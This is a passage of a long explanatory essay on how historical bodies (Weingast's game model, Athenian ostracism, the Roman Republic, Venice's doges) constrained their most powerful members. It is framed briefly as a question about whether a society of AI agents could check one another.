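# Which historical institutions constrained their most powerful members, and what this implies for a society of AI agents

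## What it means to constrain the strongest member

Most political bodies have one member stronger than any other. A kingdom has its king, a merchant republic its richest family, a league the state with the largest army, a ruling committee its general secretary. For at least 2,500 years, weaker members have tried to constrain the strongest with councils, charters, short terms of office, vetoes and threats to leave. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries. In other places, the strongest member took over or ignored the body meant to check it.

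The *dominant member* is the person, office, family or state that is more powerful than any other single member. A *constraint* is a rule or body that stops the dominant member from doing something it wants to do and could otherwise do, or penalizes it for doing so. The historical question is which conditions distinguish the constraints that held from those that failed.

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to pursue tasks over many steps with little supervision. Researchers disagree about where their safety should come from. It could come from a single AI system or controlling system, whose safety rests on its own design and values. Or it could come from a society of many agents with separate tasks or owners, whose safety rests on rules, rivalry and mutual checks. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, favour the society, on the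 principle that "Power must check power". If safety is to depend on that principle, it matters how often, and under what conditions, powerful members have been constrained in the past.

### A test for constraint

Suppose a charter forbids a king to levy new taxes without a council's consent, and he levies none for twenty years. The charter may have constrained him. But he may have owned silver mines and not needed the money, or he may have had no tax collectors outside his own estates, so that a new tax would have failed with or without a charter.

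A rule constrains the dominant member only if that member wanted to act, could have acted without the rule, and was either stopped or penalized by it. A king who gives up his war when the council refuses him a tax is constrained. So is a king who levies the tax anyway and loses his throne over it. A king who levies the tax and loses nothing is not constrained, even if the charter stays in force on paper.

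The middle question, what the ruler would have done without the rule, is the hard one because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is usually indirect and falls short of proof. It comes from what the same ruler did in territories where the rule did not apply, or what a neighboring ruler of similar means did without any such rule.

It is easy to mistake a weak ruler for a constrained one, because weak rulers are the ones who tend to accept constraints. In *Why Do Leaders Institutionalize?*, Meng (2020) argues this for dictatorships. A leader who comes to power weak faces other powerful people who could remove him. He can offer them money or favours today, but if they are strong enough, no single year's payment will satisfy them, and they have no reason to trust that he will keep paying. He can instead give them cabinet posts and constitutional rules, which leave them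 better placed to overthrow him later. In the two-period bargaining model of *Accessing the State*, weak leaders stay in power by weakening themselves further in this way.

A ruler may sign a charter and obey it because he is weak. The charter can still constrain him later if it has given other people control of soldiers, money or offices. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain leaders only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen possible challengers. The ruler's conduct is therefore most informative some years after the signing, when he has recovered his strength and would like his old freedom back.

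Studying only institutions that survived can also make their constraints look more effective than they were. Imagine a hundred cities with identical charters. In eighty of them, nobody with both the ambition and the means to overturn the charter ever appears. In the other twenty somebody does, and all twenty charters fall within a generation. A historian who studies only the eighty cities whose charters lasted will conclude that charters work, even though the charter failed every time anyone tested it. This is selection bias, because the sample leaves out the institutions whose constraints failed. Pairing each success with a failure of a similar kind helps, but it cannot recover the failures that left no records.

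A count of thwarted rulers can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it would leave out the strongest constraints. If a threat is so convincing that no ruler ever defies it, there are no attempts, trials or depositions to count.

### Promises with no outside enforcer

A council cheated by its king cannot enforce their agreement the way a shopkeeper can enforce a contract in court, because the officers who would enforce it work for the king. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the general point that those who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions, because no outside agency has the force to hold them to the bargain. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) reviewed several fields in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* and found that most of the work on law passed over this problem. It assumed either that a government could already punish offenders, which is no help when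 the offender runs the government, or that people are naturally inclined to follow rules.

In a *self-enforcing institution*, the rules hold without an outside enforcer because each member finds it best to keep them and to punish breaches. This includes the strongest member, which keeps the rules because it expects the others to punish it enough that it would lose more from a breach than it would gain.

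Dominant members sometimes want to be constrained. A claimant to a throne needs supporters, and they will not fight very hard if they expect him to drop them after the victory. He needs to make a *credible commitment*, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would leave him worse off than keeping it. An absolute ruler is badly placed to make one, since he faces no consequences for what he does later. But if the only consequence of breaking a promise is punishment by others, the promise is only as reliable as their ability to act together, and they may not be able to.

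### Weingast's ruler and two groups

The standard treatment of the problem is political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). It treats the policing of a ruler as a *coordination problem*, in which a challenge succeeds only if enough members join and anyone who challenges alone loses. The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can take from both groups, one, or neither. The groups then decide, separately and at the same time, whether to challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups take part.

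Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. In each seizure, the victim loses 6 units and the ruler gains 3, while the other 3 are wasted. If the ruler takes from both groups, A and B, each will challenge him if it trusts the other to do the same. But the ruler can instead take only from A and give 1 of his 3 units to B. B then does better by not challenging him, and because A knows this, A doesn't challenge him either. If the game is played once by players who care only about their own payoffs, it has three equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone), and in all of them the ruler takes from at least one group.

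Weingast solves this problem by repeating the game. Suppose it goes on indefinitely and everyone follows the same understanding: A and B challenge any seizure, whoever the victim is, and if either ever fails to do so, cooperation ends and the ruler takes from both from then on. Suppose also that challenging a seizure lowers B's payoff by 1. If B stands with A, B gives up 2 today, the bribe plus the 1 lost by challenging. If B stays quiet, B keeps the 2 but loses 6 in every later period. If B values a unit next period at a fraction *d* of a unit today, the future losses add up to 6*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 whenever *d* is above 1/4. So B need not be especially patient or public-spirited to defend A, and the ruler, who can work this out too, never attempts a seizure.

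This hopeful result needs two qualifications. First, the same repeated game has another equilibrium in which the ruler robs A forever while B does nothing, so the model shows that citizens *can* hold a ruler to limits but not whether they will. Second, the ruler can also respond to past actions. Cason and Mui point out that if B challenges him, he can make B the next victim and bribe A. Even a B who objects to the robbery of A may then hesitate, not knowing whether A would defend B in turn.

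They tested this with student volunteers in groups of three, using neutral labels, with one player in the ruler's role. When the groups changed each period and players could not communicate, rulers took from at least one subject 92.5% of the time. Letting the two subjects exchange private, non-binding messages about their intentions lowered the rate to 75.3%. Keeping the same three people together for fifty periods, without messages, lowered it to 67.4%. With both messages and fixed groups, it fell below 45%.

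Early on, some rulers tried taking from both subjects at once, and the two resisted together 69% of the time. After the first ten periods, nearly all seizures were divide-and-conquer. The bribed subject's signal mattered most. Joint resistance almost never happened unless that subject had signalled a willingness to resist, and it happened between 48% and 70% of the time when both had. In one variant, the experimenters shuffled the subjects' labels every period so that the ruler could not tell who had defied him, and joint resistance in the later periods rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. The players were students competing for modest sums against a ruler with no soldiers, so the percentages will not carry over to a medieval kingdom. But it is probably still true there that joint resistance depends most on the bribed group, and that a ruler who can see who is conspiring with whom has a large advantage.

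The experiment also produced a small selection bias. Seizures late in a game met less resistance than early ones because rulers had usually stopped when resistance worked. An observer who saw only the late seizures would have concluded that resisting was pointless.

### What a written rule adds

Thousands of people can't easily coordinate through private messages, but a public rule can partly replace them. If everyone knows that the ruler may not tax without consent, and knows that everyone else knows it, an unauthorised tax alerts all of them at once. Hadfield and Weingast base their account of law on this point. In their account, ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations, so they need a clear, open and stable shared standard of what deserves punishment. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022), an explainer that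 draws on this work, describes the English Bill of Rights as enabling citizens to "recognize, agree, and act" when the crown broke the rules.

Elections can work in the same way. Citizens see different things and judge a government's performance differently, so a scheduled election is a much better basis for joint action than general discontent. Fearon (2011) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that when electoral rules are known, a ruler who suspends the vote or blatantly rigs it gives citizens a public signal to rebel. In the model that Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) present in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, nothing obliges a loser to leave office. The electoral rule is a focal point on which people's expectations converge, and losers step down because staying would bring people into the streets.

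A dominant member that understands this will avoid clear breaches of the rules. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, examines acts that the rules allow but that are not commonly known to be allowed. A president who enlarged the United States Supreme Court to appoint allies would be an example, since the Constitution does not fix the number of justices. Some citizens would protest and others would not, and each group would then doubt whether the other cares about the rules. When a real breach followed, fewer people would expect others to protest, so fewer would protest themselves. Ingham's theory therefore implies that an aspiring autocrat has a reason to seek out such acts.

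Weingast's model implies that writing the rule down helps people who would act if they were sure the others would too. But it does not change the payoff of a group that has taken the bribe and does not care what happens later.

### The closing window

So far the ruler's strength has stayed fixed, but it could also grow. Suppose a body has eleven members, a ruler with a strength of 4 and ten others with a strength of 1 each, and the stronger side wins any fight. A lone challenger would lose to the ruler, but five together would win, 5 against 4. Now suppose the ruler's strength grows by 20% each period while the others' strength stays the same.

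| Periods elapsed | Strength of the dominant member | Challengers needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.76 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.91 | 7 |
| 4 | 8.29 | 9 |
| 5 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 6 | 11.94 | more than there are |

All ten together can still win after five periods, by 10 to 9.95, but not after six. This can happen even if the body's rules have not changed and all ten are as willing to enforce them as before.

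In practice, the ten have less time to act than the last row suggests. At the start, the dominant member would have to keep six of them from joining against it to be safe. After four periods it needs to buy off only two, and after five only one. Dividing the ten gets easier as the gap widens, so they may lose their real chance to constrain the dominant member while their combined strength is still greater.

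Formal work also suggests that rules are harder to sustain without an outside enforcer when members are unequal. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, lists among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution that no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* similarly finds that the more unequal repeat traders are in size, the harder it is for honest dealing to sustain itself, and that beyond some point it requires a formal institution with the power to coerce. Traders can sometimes appeal to such an institution, but members of a sovereign council generally have no such recourse against their strongest member. A long record of success is little reassurance, because self-enforcing institutions can set off the processes that end them, as Greif and Laitin (2004) stress in *A theory of endogenous institutional change*. For example,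 a league that makes all its members richer may make one of them richer much faster.

The ten would do best to act early, when five of them are enough. But the dominant member may not have broken any rule by then, because a rule against *abuse* doesn't apply until abuse occurs. A limit on *strength*, such as a cap on troops or a fixed term of office, can prompt the challengers to act while they still have more members than they need. The drawback is that they must then act against a member whose only offense so far is growing stronger.

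## Athens and Rome: ostracism, shared office and private armies

Athens limited the power of individuals through ostracism. Each winter, its citizens could vote to exile one man for ten years without accusing him of any offense. The name comes from the *ostraka*, the pieces of broken pottery they used as ballots.

Earlier Athenian factions had used exile much more brutally. *Conflict, democracy and voter choice* (Tridimas 2016) describes a cycle in which the winning aristocrats expelled the losers in large numbers, and the losers came back, sometimes with foreign help, to expel the winners. In 507 BC the aristocrat Isagoras called in Spartan troops, and his rival Cleisthenes fled along with seven hundred families. The Athenians rose up and besieged the Spartans, who withdrew. Cleisthenes came home and gave ordinary citizens a much larger share in government. Most historians also credit him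 with the law on ostracism, though the Athenians didn't use it for another twenty years.

### How an ostracism worked

Every year the assembly, the open meeting of male citizens, had to decide whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody made a speech or named a candidate. The citizens voted by show of hands, and if the majority was against it, the assembly did not take up the question again until the following winter.

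If the majority voted in favor, a second vote followed some weeks later in the agora, the main public square. *Pruning of the People* (Salamanca, 2023) points out that the gap gave people time to argue informally about whom to remove. Officials fenced off the square and left ten entrances, one for each of the city's tribes. Each voter brought a potsherd with a name scratched on it and handed it in face down. The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs and leave. He kept his property and the income from it, his family could stay, and after ten years he could return with full rights.

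The vote also had a threshold of 6,000, but ancient writers disagree about what it meant. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, writes that the officials first counted all the potsherds and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. According to other ancient texts, which CSUN (California State University, Northridge) has collected in translation, a man was exiled only if 6,000 votes were cast against him. If 7,000 citizens voted and the man named most often received 3,000 votes, he would be exiled under Plutarch's account but not under the other.

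Most modern scholars follow Plutarch. The historian Marek Węcowski thinks there was no threshold, but a 2023 review of his book, *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose*, found this too speculative. Tridimas cites an estimate that perhaps 3,000 people attended a fifth-century assembly, so on either ancient reading a valid ostracism needed at least twice the usual turnout.

Tridimas's model offers an explanation for why an aristocrat like Cleisthenes would introduce a law that others could use against him. In the model, a leader compares the payoff from fighting for power with the payoff from competing for votes. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has wealth of 10 and that power would bring him another 40. If he fights, he has an even chance of winning, the fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and arming his followers costs him 2. If he loses, he loses everything. His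 expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 − 2, or 18.

If he competes for votes instead, he again has an even chance of winning. He spends 1 on winning support and runs a 10% risk of ostracism, which would cost him a fifth of his wealth. His expected gain from power is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40, or 18, and he keeps 8.8 of his wealth on average, for a total of 26.8. Most of the improvement comes from what he keeps if he loses. Because ostracism is temporary and leaves him most of his wealth, a strong man has much less reason to resist it than to resist ruin.

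An ostracized Athenian would also have had trouble resisting, because many of the city's infantrymen and rowers were citizens who had just voted to exile him. No ancient source reports that an ostracized Athenian led an army back to the city.

### Whom the Athenians removed

Historians know of ten reasonably certain ostracisms, though some count a few more or fewer. Five took place in the 480s BC. The first three removed "friends of the tyrants", meaning supporters of the family that had ruled Athens until 510 BC. After that the Athenians began to ostracize anyone who seemed too powerful, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school.

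Some of these votes effectively settled an argument over policy. In the late 480s Themistocles wanted to spend the silver from a newly found deposit on warships, and Aristides opposed him. The Athenians ostracized Aristides, and Themistocles got his fleet. When the Persians invaded, the city recalled its exiles, and Aristides fought for it. The Athenians ostracized Themistocles around 470, and in 461 they ostracized Cimon, a rich general who favored friendship with Sparta. Like Aristides, Cimon returned early.

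The ostracism of about 442 BC is harder to describe as a constraint on the strongest, because it removed the weaker of two rivals. It expelled Thucydides, son of Melesias (not the historian), who led the opposition to Pericles. His side had accused Pericles of paying for Athenian buildings with money from the city's allies. With Thucydides gone, Pericles had no serious rival, and the Athenians elected him general for fifteen years in a row. An ostracism expels the man who receives the most votes against him, and a dominant member with a large popular following may not be that man.

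Athens ostracized only ten people in about seventy years, and historians disagree about what this rarity means. Forsdyke (2009), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, argues that ostracism was primarily symbolic. In her account, the yearly vote on whether to hold an ostracism reminded aristocrats that the people now controlled exile, and the mild penalty set democracy apart from the mass expulsions of the past. She rejects the old view that the Athenians aimed ostracism at would-be tyrants, because they had much harsher laws for that.

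A 2006 review of *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* accepts most of this but not the last point. The laws against tyranny applied only once somebody had tried to seize power, and they were useless if he succeeded. Ostracism required no charge, so the Athenians could use it on a man who merely looked dangerous. This seems right, since a mild way of preventing a coup is useful even when the penalties for one are harsh. Tridimas objects instead that Forsdyke's account treats the people as united against the elite, when different citizens probably backed different leaders.

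Węcowski takes the rarity of ostracism as a sign of success. A politician who pushed for a vote to get rid of a rival might be exiled himself, so every politician had a reason to compromise before a quarrel went that far. If this is right, the ten known cases badly understate the law's effect. This is hard to check, because a compromise made to avoid an ostracism would look much like any other.

The last ostracism took place around 416 BC. The two leading politicians were Nicias, who wanted peace with Sparta, and Alcibiades, who wanted war. Plutarch writes in *Life of Nicias* that a lesser politician, Hyperbolus, stirred up the people against both, expecting to rival whichever one remained. Nicias and Alcibiades met secretly and united their followers, and the Athenians ostracized Hyperbolus instead.

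Suppose 6,500 citizens vote, of whom 2,700 follow Nicias, 2,700 follow Alcibiades and 1,100 follow neither. If each faction votes against the other's leader, the 1,100 decide which of the two strongest men must leave. If both factions name Hyperbolus instead, he gets 5,400 votes and is ostracized however the 1,100 vote. This is *capture*, the control of a checking body by the people it was meant to check.

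The story may not be true. Plutarch mentions that the philosopher Theophrastus named a different man, Phaeax, as Alcibiades's partner. The historian Thucydides, who was alive at the time, attributes the result to Hyperbolus's bad character and mentions no pact. Forsdyke doubts that politicians could have steered so many voters. If the law required 6,000 votes against one man, the two factions in the example would also have needed votes from outside their ranks.

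The Athenians never ostracized anyone after Hyperbolus, though they kept the law. Plutarch says they felt the vote on him had degraded the practice. In the following century they more often dealt with dangerous politicians through the courts, where they had to bring a charge.

### How the Roman Republic divided power

The Roman Republic limited individual power by making men share high office and hold it only briefly. Two consuls headed the state and commanded its armies. Each could block the other, and both left office after a year. A law of 180 BC set minimum ages for the higher offices, and in the late Republic a man normally had to be about 42 to become consul. A former consul had to wait ten years before holding the office again, and around 151 BC the Romans banned second consulships altogether.

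The common people elected ten tribunes each year to protect them against officials. A single tribune could veto a law, block a Senate decision or prevent the Senate from meeting. Tribunes were sacrosanct, which meant that harming one was an offense against the gods.

The Senate, a council of about 300 men, most of them former officeholders, controlled the treasury. A consul in the field had almost unlimited authority over his troops, but he could not get grain, clothing or pay for them without the Senate's consent. When his year in office ended, the Senate decided whether to replace him or extend his command.

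These arrangements varied in age, but they held for more than two centuries before 133 BC, and no general seized Rome in that time. The Romans bent the rules in emergencies. During the war against Hannibal, they re-elected experienced consuls and sent Publius Scipio to command in Spain when he was only about 25.

Scipio's later career is a reasonable test of the system. He defeated Hannibal in 202 BC and became the most famous man in Rome. In the 180s his enemies pursued him and his brother over money from a war in Asia. Ancient accounts of the proceedings conflict, and some place his death in Rome, but in the best-known version he withdrew to his estate on the coast and spent the rest of his life there. If that is right, he presumably wanted to remain a leading figure, and his rivals stopped him. He may not have been able to fight back, because the soldiers who had won his victories had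 gone home long before.

### From Tiberius Gracchus to the Rubicon

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take back public land that rich men held above a legal limit and give it to the poor. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Tiberius then persuaded the assembly to remove Octavius from office, which apparently no one had ever done. The veto had depended on a shared belief that nobody would depose a tribune, and it failed once a popular majority was willing to do so.

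After Tiberius overrode another tribune's veto, the Senate tried to withhold money from his land program, so he claimed a legacy that a foreign king had left to Rome. When he stood for a second term, a group of senators and their supporters beat him to death while he was still tribune. His brother Gaius died in similar violence in 121 BC. StrategyPage, reviewing the historian Edward Watts's *Mortal Republic*, puts the number of followers killed at more than 3,000.

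As consul in 107 BC, Gaius Marius wanted command of a war in North Africa. The Senate had already extended another general's command there, but the assembly gave it to Marius. Two years later, migrating peoples from the north destroyed two Roman armies, and frightened voters elected Marius consul for five years running, from 104 to 100 BC, despite legal limits on re-election. Those limits failed because the assembly that elected consuls could also set its laws aside.

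Marius also enlisted men without property. Earlier soldiers had usually owned farms to return to, but his recruits needed a living after discharge, and a friendly tribune got them land. Historians no longer believe that Marius created a professional army in a single step. "Unlearning the Marian Reforms", whose abstract appears in *Gap Week* (2026), deals with the longer change from a conscripted militia to long-service professionals. Marius obeyed the Senate when it asked him to put down his own allies in 100 BC, and he left office at the end of the year.

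In 88 BC the Senate assigned the consul Lucius Sulla a war against Mithridates, a wealthy king in the East. A tribune persuaded the assembly to transfer the command to Marius. Sulla went to his army and told the soldiers, who feared that Marius would take other men to the East and they would lose their chance of plunder. They stoned to death the officers who came to take over, and Sulla then led the army against Rome. Senior officials met him on the road and forbade him to advance, but the soldiers broke the officials' symbols of office and sent them back. The assembly could lawfully take away Sulla's command, but the city had no troops ready to make him give it up.

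After a second civil war, Sulla became dictator with no fixed term. He had lists of his enemies posted, and anyone could kill the men on them for a reward. He then tried to stop anyone else from taking power as he had. He restored the ten-year wait between consulships, enlarged the Senate, made it treason for a governor to lead his army out of his province without permission, and stripped the tribunes of most of their power. Then he retired. Most of these rules stayed in force, but his own career had shown that an army could override them.

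One of his lieutenants, Gnaeus Pompey, had already begun to do so. Pompey had raised a private army for Sulla at 23, and in 70 BC he became consul at 35 without having held any of the lower offices. He and his colleague restored the tribunes' powers. In 67 BC a tribune, Aulus Gabinius, proposed giving Pompey a three-year command against the pirates, covering the whole Mediterranean and its coasts up to fifty miles inland. Another tribune, Lucius Trebellius, vetoed the proposal. Gabinius called a vote to depose him, as Tiberius had done with Octavius sixty-six years earlier. After seventeen of the thirty-five tribes had voted against him, one short of a majority, Trebellius withdrew his veto.

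A further law gave Pompey command of the war against Mithridates. Many senators dreaded his return, but when he landed in Italy in 62 BC he sent his soldiers home. The Senate then delayed granting those soldiers land and ratifying his settlement of the East. Having got very little for giving up his army, Pompey turned to Julius Caesar, who secured both as consul in 59 BC.

Caesar's fellow consul, Marcus Bibulus, tried to block the land law, but a crowd drove him from the Forum. He spent most of the year at home announcing bad omens, while people joked that the two consuls were Julius and Caesar. Sharing the office did not constrain Caesar because his colleague could not safely leave his house. A tribune's law then gave Caesar a five-year command in the north, which he and his allies later had renewed. He conquered Gaul, roughly modern France, and used the proceeds to pay troops and buy political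 support, which greatly weakened the Senate's control of supplies.

By 50 BC the Senate wanted Caesar to give up his army, and Caesar wanted to move straight from his command to a second consulship. A tribune proposed that he and Pompey disarm together. The senators voted for this by about 370 to 22, but the presiding consul opposed it, and the vote had no effect. Neither man trusted the other to disarm, and the senators had no soldiers of their own to enforce the agreement.

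In January 49 BC the Senate ordered Caesar to dismiss his army. Two tribunes on his side vetoed the order, and the Senate overrode them with an emergency decree. Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the river that marked the edge of his province, with troops that *Rethinking the fall of Rome's republic* (Dizikes, 2011) calls "effectively his own personal army". He defeated Pompey and became dictator for life. Senators murdered him in 44 BC, but more civil wars followed, and from 27 BC his heir Augustus ruled as the first emperor.

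### Why the Roman checks stopped working

Many historians explain the Republic's collapse mainly by its soldiers' loyalties. Macmillan's *Civil War and the Destruction of the Republic*, a textbook chapter, blames the "client armies" that Marius created. *The Historiography of the Late Roman Republic* similarly describes legions loyal to the leaders who rewarded them rather than to the state. This explains why Sulla's army marched when the assembly dismissed him, although his men were thinking mainly about plunder. It fits Pompey's troops less well, since they went home in 62 BC before receiving any land. Control over rewards let a general use his army against Rome, but he still had to decide to do so.

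The Senate could have weakened that control by routinely giving every discharged soldier land or money, but it never did. Augustus set up a treasury for this purpose in AD 6, which suggests that it was feasible. *How Republics Die*, a collection of essays on Rome and later collapses, includes a chapter on "reform unwillingness", the elite's tendency to resist constitutional change. In the case of the veterans, that unwillingness let ambitious generals offer soldiers rewards that the state did not guarantee.

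Another explanation is that the Romans stopped respecting their unwritten rules. *Fall of the Roman Republic* recounts the historian Sallust's view that victory over Carthage had corrupted the Roman character, and Watts's *Mortal Republic* describes a slower decay of political norms. There is some good evidence for a change. All but one of Sulla's senior officers reportedly deserted him when he marched on Rome in 88 BC, but only one of Caesar's leading officers deserted when Caesar marched on Rome in 49 BC. However, Caesar's officers had grown rich under him during years in Gaul, so they too may have been following their interests.

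The decay of norms also explains the two vetoes well. Octavius held out in 133 BC because he probably did not expect the assembly to depose him, while Trebellius knew in 67 BC that it could. The decay of norms explains less about the first breach. The land dispute of 133 BC set rich men's holdings against the needs of poor citizens, and neither side thought it was giving up Roman tradition.

According to a 2013 summary of *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic*, the historian Erich Gruen denies that either breakdown or moral decline explains the Republic's fall, and objects to interpreting its last decades in light of the civil war that ended them. On this view, elections, courts and the Senate were working until the war destroyed them. Robert Morstein-Marx, a student of Gruen's, argues similarly that Caesar did not want to be a tyrant and that compromise was possible. According to the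 Claremont Review of Books, his book puts much of the blame on the senator Cato, who would not give way.

The vote of 370 to 22 is strong evidence that most senators wanted to avoid war, and Gruen is probably right that the war of 49 BC was avoidable. But his account begins with Sulla's dictatorship, after a general had already taken Rome by force in 88 BC, and an avoidable quarrel in 49 can't explain that earlier seizure. It also doesn't explain why a failed negotiation between two men was enough to end the Republic, when Scipio's quarrels with his enemies had not led to war.

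The main difference is that Scipio had no army when his rivals challenged him. After 88 BC the Senate had no reliable way to stop a general except to commission another one. It used Pompey against rebels in the 70s, and in 52 BC, with gangs fighting in the streets, it made him sole consul for several months, despite the rule that there be two. In 49 BC it relied on him again, against Caesar, though if he had won, it would then have needed a way to constrain him.

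## Venice and Genoa: councils that bound the head of state

The Roman Republic gave each consul a colleague and a single year in office. Venice's head of state, the doge, had no colleague and served for life, yet the city remained a republic until 1797. This was not assured at first. Venetians elected their early doges, but the doges then had full authority over war, justice and administration, and no written rule limited them.

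### How doges lost control of the succession

Historians disagree about how strong the early doges were. Some describe them as near-tyrants, while others note that rivals often murdered them or forced them out. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), instead use surviving records to examine whether a doge could pass the office to a relative. They traced the family ties of the doges from 810 to 1328 and counted a family as a dynasty if it handed on the office at least twice. Between 810 and 1032, every doge was related to another doge, and most belonged to one of three dynasties. One of these, the Candiano, held the office for four consecutive generations.

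The Orseolo were the last of the three. Otto Orseolo, the son and grandson of doges, made one of his brothers head of the Venetian church and another a bishop. In 1026 he blocked a member of the Flabanico family from a bishopric, and Domenico Flabanico, a wealthy silk merchant, led a revolt that drove Otto into exile. Otto almost regained power in 1031–1032, but Flabanico prevailed and became doge. From then on, a doge could not appoint his successor, and he had to consult two judges and abide by their decisions. Doges had always been elected and answerable to judges in principle, but Flabanico's successors kept to these principles in practice.

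Puga and Trefler find only one dynasty after 1032, the Michiel. But that family held the office for 53 of the 75 years before 1171, which looks much like the pattern before 1032. Castagnetti (1995), in *Il primo comune*, points out that the Venetians never passed a law against hereditary succession, and that it returned in disguised form around 1100. However, a relative directly succeeded a Michiel doge only once, in 1130, and he was a son-in-law. The other times, a doge from another family came in between. The settlement of 1032 probably kept doges from installing their heirs, though a powerful family could still win elections.

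Puga and Trefler attribute the change to trade. In the 960s the Byzantine Empire regained control of the eastern Mediterranean sea lanes, and many Venetian merchants got rich. Leading citizens endorsed the doge's official documents, and the number of endorsers on surviving documents rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. About 59% of the legible names on these documents came from families that had never appeared in a Venetian record before. The newcomers could take on a doge only by acting together. A second wave of new names appeared in the 1090s, after Byzantium gave Venetian merchants duty-free access to 23 ports in return for naval help.

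The argument rests mainly on timing. A list of endorsers shows who had gained status, but not who fought the Orseolo or why. Still, the man who replaced them was a merchant, as were most later doges, which fits the explanation well.

### The murder of 1172 and the doge's oath

By 1143 a council of "wise men" shared in governing Venice, and the people had sworn to obey its decisions. Castagnetti finds the first certain record of the council in a dispute about a religious procession. The council became much more important after a disaster abroad. In March 1171 the Byzantine emperor arrested some 10,000 Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale Michiel II sent a fleet to get them back, but the expedition failed, and in May 1172 a crowd in Venice killed him.

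The leading families quickly set up the Great Council, an assembly of about 480 men, which appointed eleven electors to choose the next doge. Until then, a mass meeting of citizens had chosen the doge by acclamation. The reform took power from ordinary people as well as from the doge.

The Great Council then restricted the doge in two ways. For every important decision, he needed the consent of six councillors, whom the Great Council elected and could hold to account. He also had to swear a public oath, the *promissione*, which barred him from taking state property, presiding over a case against himself and, by 1193, corresponding with foreign princes on his own. These rules denied him much of what he would have needed for a takeover, such as public money for his followers and a private agreement with a foreign army. The historian Thomas Madden, whom Puga and Trefler quote, writes that by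 1192 the doge "could do almost nothing without approval of the council."

The Great Council lengthened the doge's oath each time a doge died, before it elected the next one. From 1229 a commission of five "correctors" proposed the changes. The timing helped the council because no sitting doge could defend the powers of the office, and anyone who wanted to be doge had to accept the new terms. If a strong doge won some freedom, the council could take it back after his death. The oath of Marino Grimani, elected in 1595, ran to 108 pages, and the last doge's ran to 301.

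The historian Giovanni Florio (Ateneo Veneto, 2025) traces one of these restrictions over three centuries. By the late 1300s a doge could not leave the lagoon without his councils' consent. The princely manner of Doge Agostino Barbarigo alarmed the nobles, and in 1501, after his death, the Great Council added a fine of 1,000 ducats for leaving without consent. It also created magistrates to investigate each dead doge's conduct and penalize his breaches of the oath, so even a doge who expected to die in office had to consider the consequences for his heirs.

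The council sometimes relaxed the rule. It allowed Grimani three or four stays outside Venice each year, but after his death in 1605 it declared this a complete exception. In 1688 it went much further and elected Francesco Morosini, who had conquered the Peloponnese and was still commanding the fleet against the Ottomans. He held the highest civil and military offices together until he died in 1694, when the council passed a law against holding both.

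The Romans also made exceptions for successful generals in wartime, and later generals used them as precedents. Venice's exception for Morosini ended with him. But he was nearly 70 when he became doge, and nothing suggests that he planned to seize power, so his career was a weaker test of Venice's limits on power than Caesar's was of Rome's.

### The election procedure of 1268

An oath does little to constrain the doge if one family can choose who becomes doge. In 1268 the Venetians adopted a ten-round procedure for electing him, which they used for more than 500 years. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) sets out the rounds as follows.

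| Round | Size of committee | How the members were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | By lot from the Great Council |
| 2 | 9 | By lot from the 30 |
| 3 | 40 | By the 9, with at least 7 votes for each |
| 4 | 12 | By lot from the 40 |
| 5 | 25 | By the 12, with at least 9 votes for each |
| 6 | 9 | By lot from the 25 |
| 7 | 45 | By the 9, with at least 7 votes for each |
| 8 | 11 | By lot from the 45 |
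| 9 | 41 | By the 11, with at least 9 votes for each |
| 10 | The doge | By the 41, with at least 25 votes |

No family could have more than one member on any committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. The electors stayed locked in a wing of the palace with the windows boarded over until they finished. This usually took a few days, though in 1618 the final round alone lasted thirty days.

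Drawing lots made bribery difficult, because nobody knew in advance which nine or eleven men would be drawn. It also kept the larger of two factions from winning every time. Molinari studies a simpler version, in which a committee drawn by lot elects the winner and a deadlock is resolved in proportion to each side's strength on the committee. A faction with 40% of a large assembly always loses if everyone votes and a simple majority wins. If nine members drawn by lot decide by simple majority, it wins about 27% of the time. If seven of the nine must agree, it wins about 36% of the time. Its chance cannot exceed 40%, so the larger faction keeps its advantage. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, find that the full procedure similarly gave minorities some opportunities while favoring the more popular candidates.

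This meant the dominant family could never be certain of controlling the dogeship, and its rivals could still win a later election after losing one. Both had less reason to fight over the result. The protection was limited because a family with many seats in the Great Council had many chances in the draw, and five members of the Contarini family became doge between 1623 and 1684.

### How the Great Council closed itself

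The procedure also depended on the Great Council being an acceptable body to draw from. In the council's first century, new families regularly joined. Puga and Trefler collected the 8,178 legible names on the surviving membership lists from 1261 to 1296 and grouped them by family. In the 1260s, 21 families held half the seats. By the 1290s, 47 of the original 162 families had dropped out, and 50 new ones held 13% of the seats. Most of the new families traded overseas. Even some great families fell in rank, including the Falier, who had already supplied two doges and went from sixth place to seventeenth.

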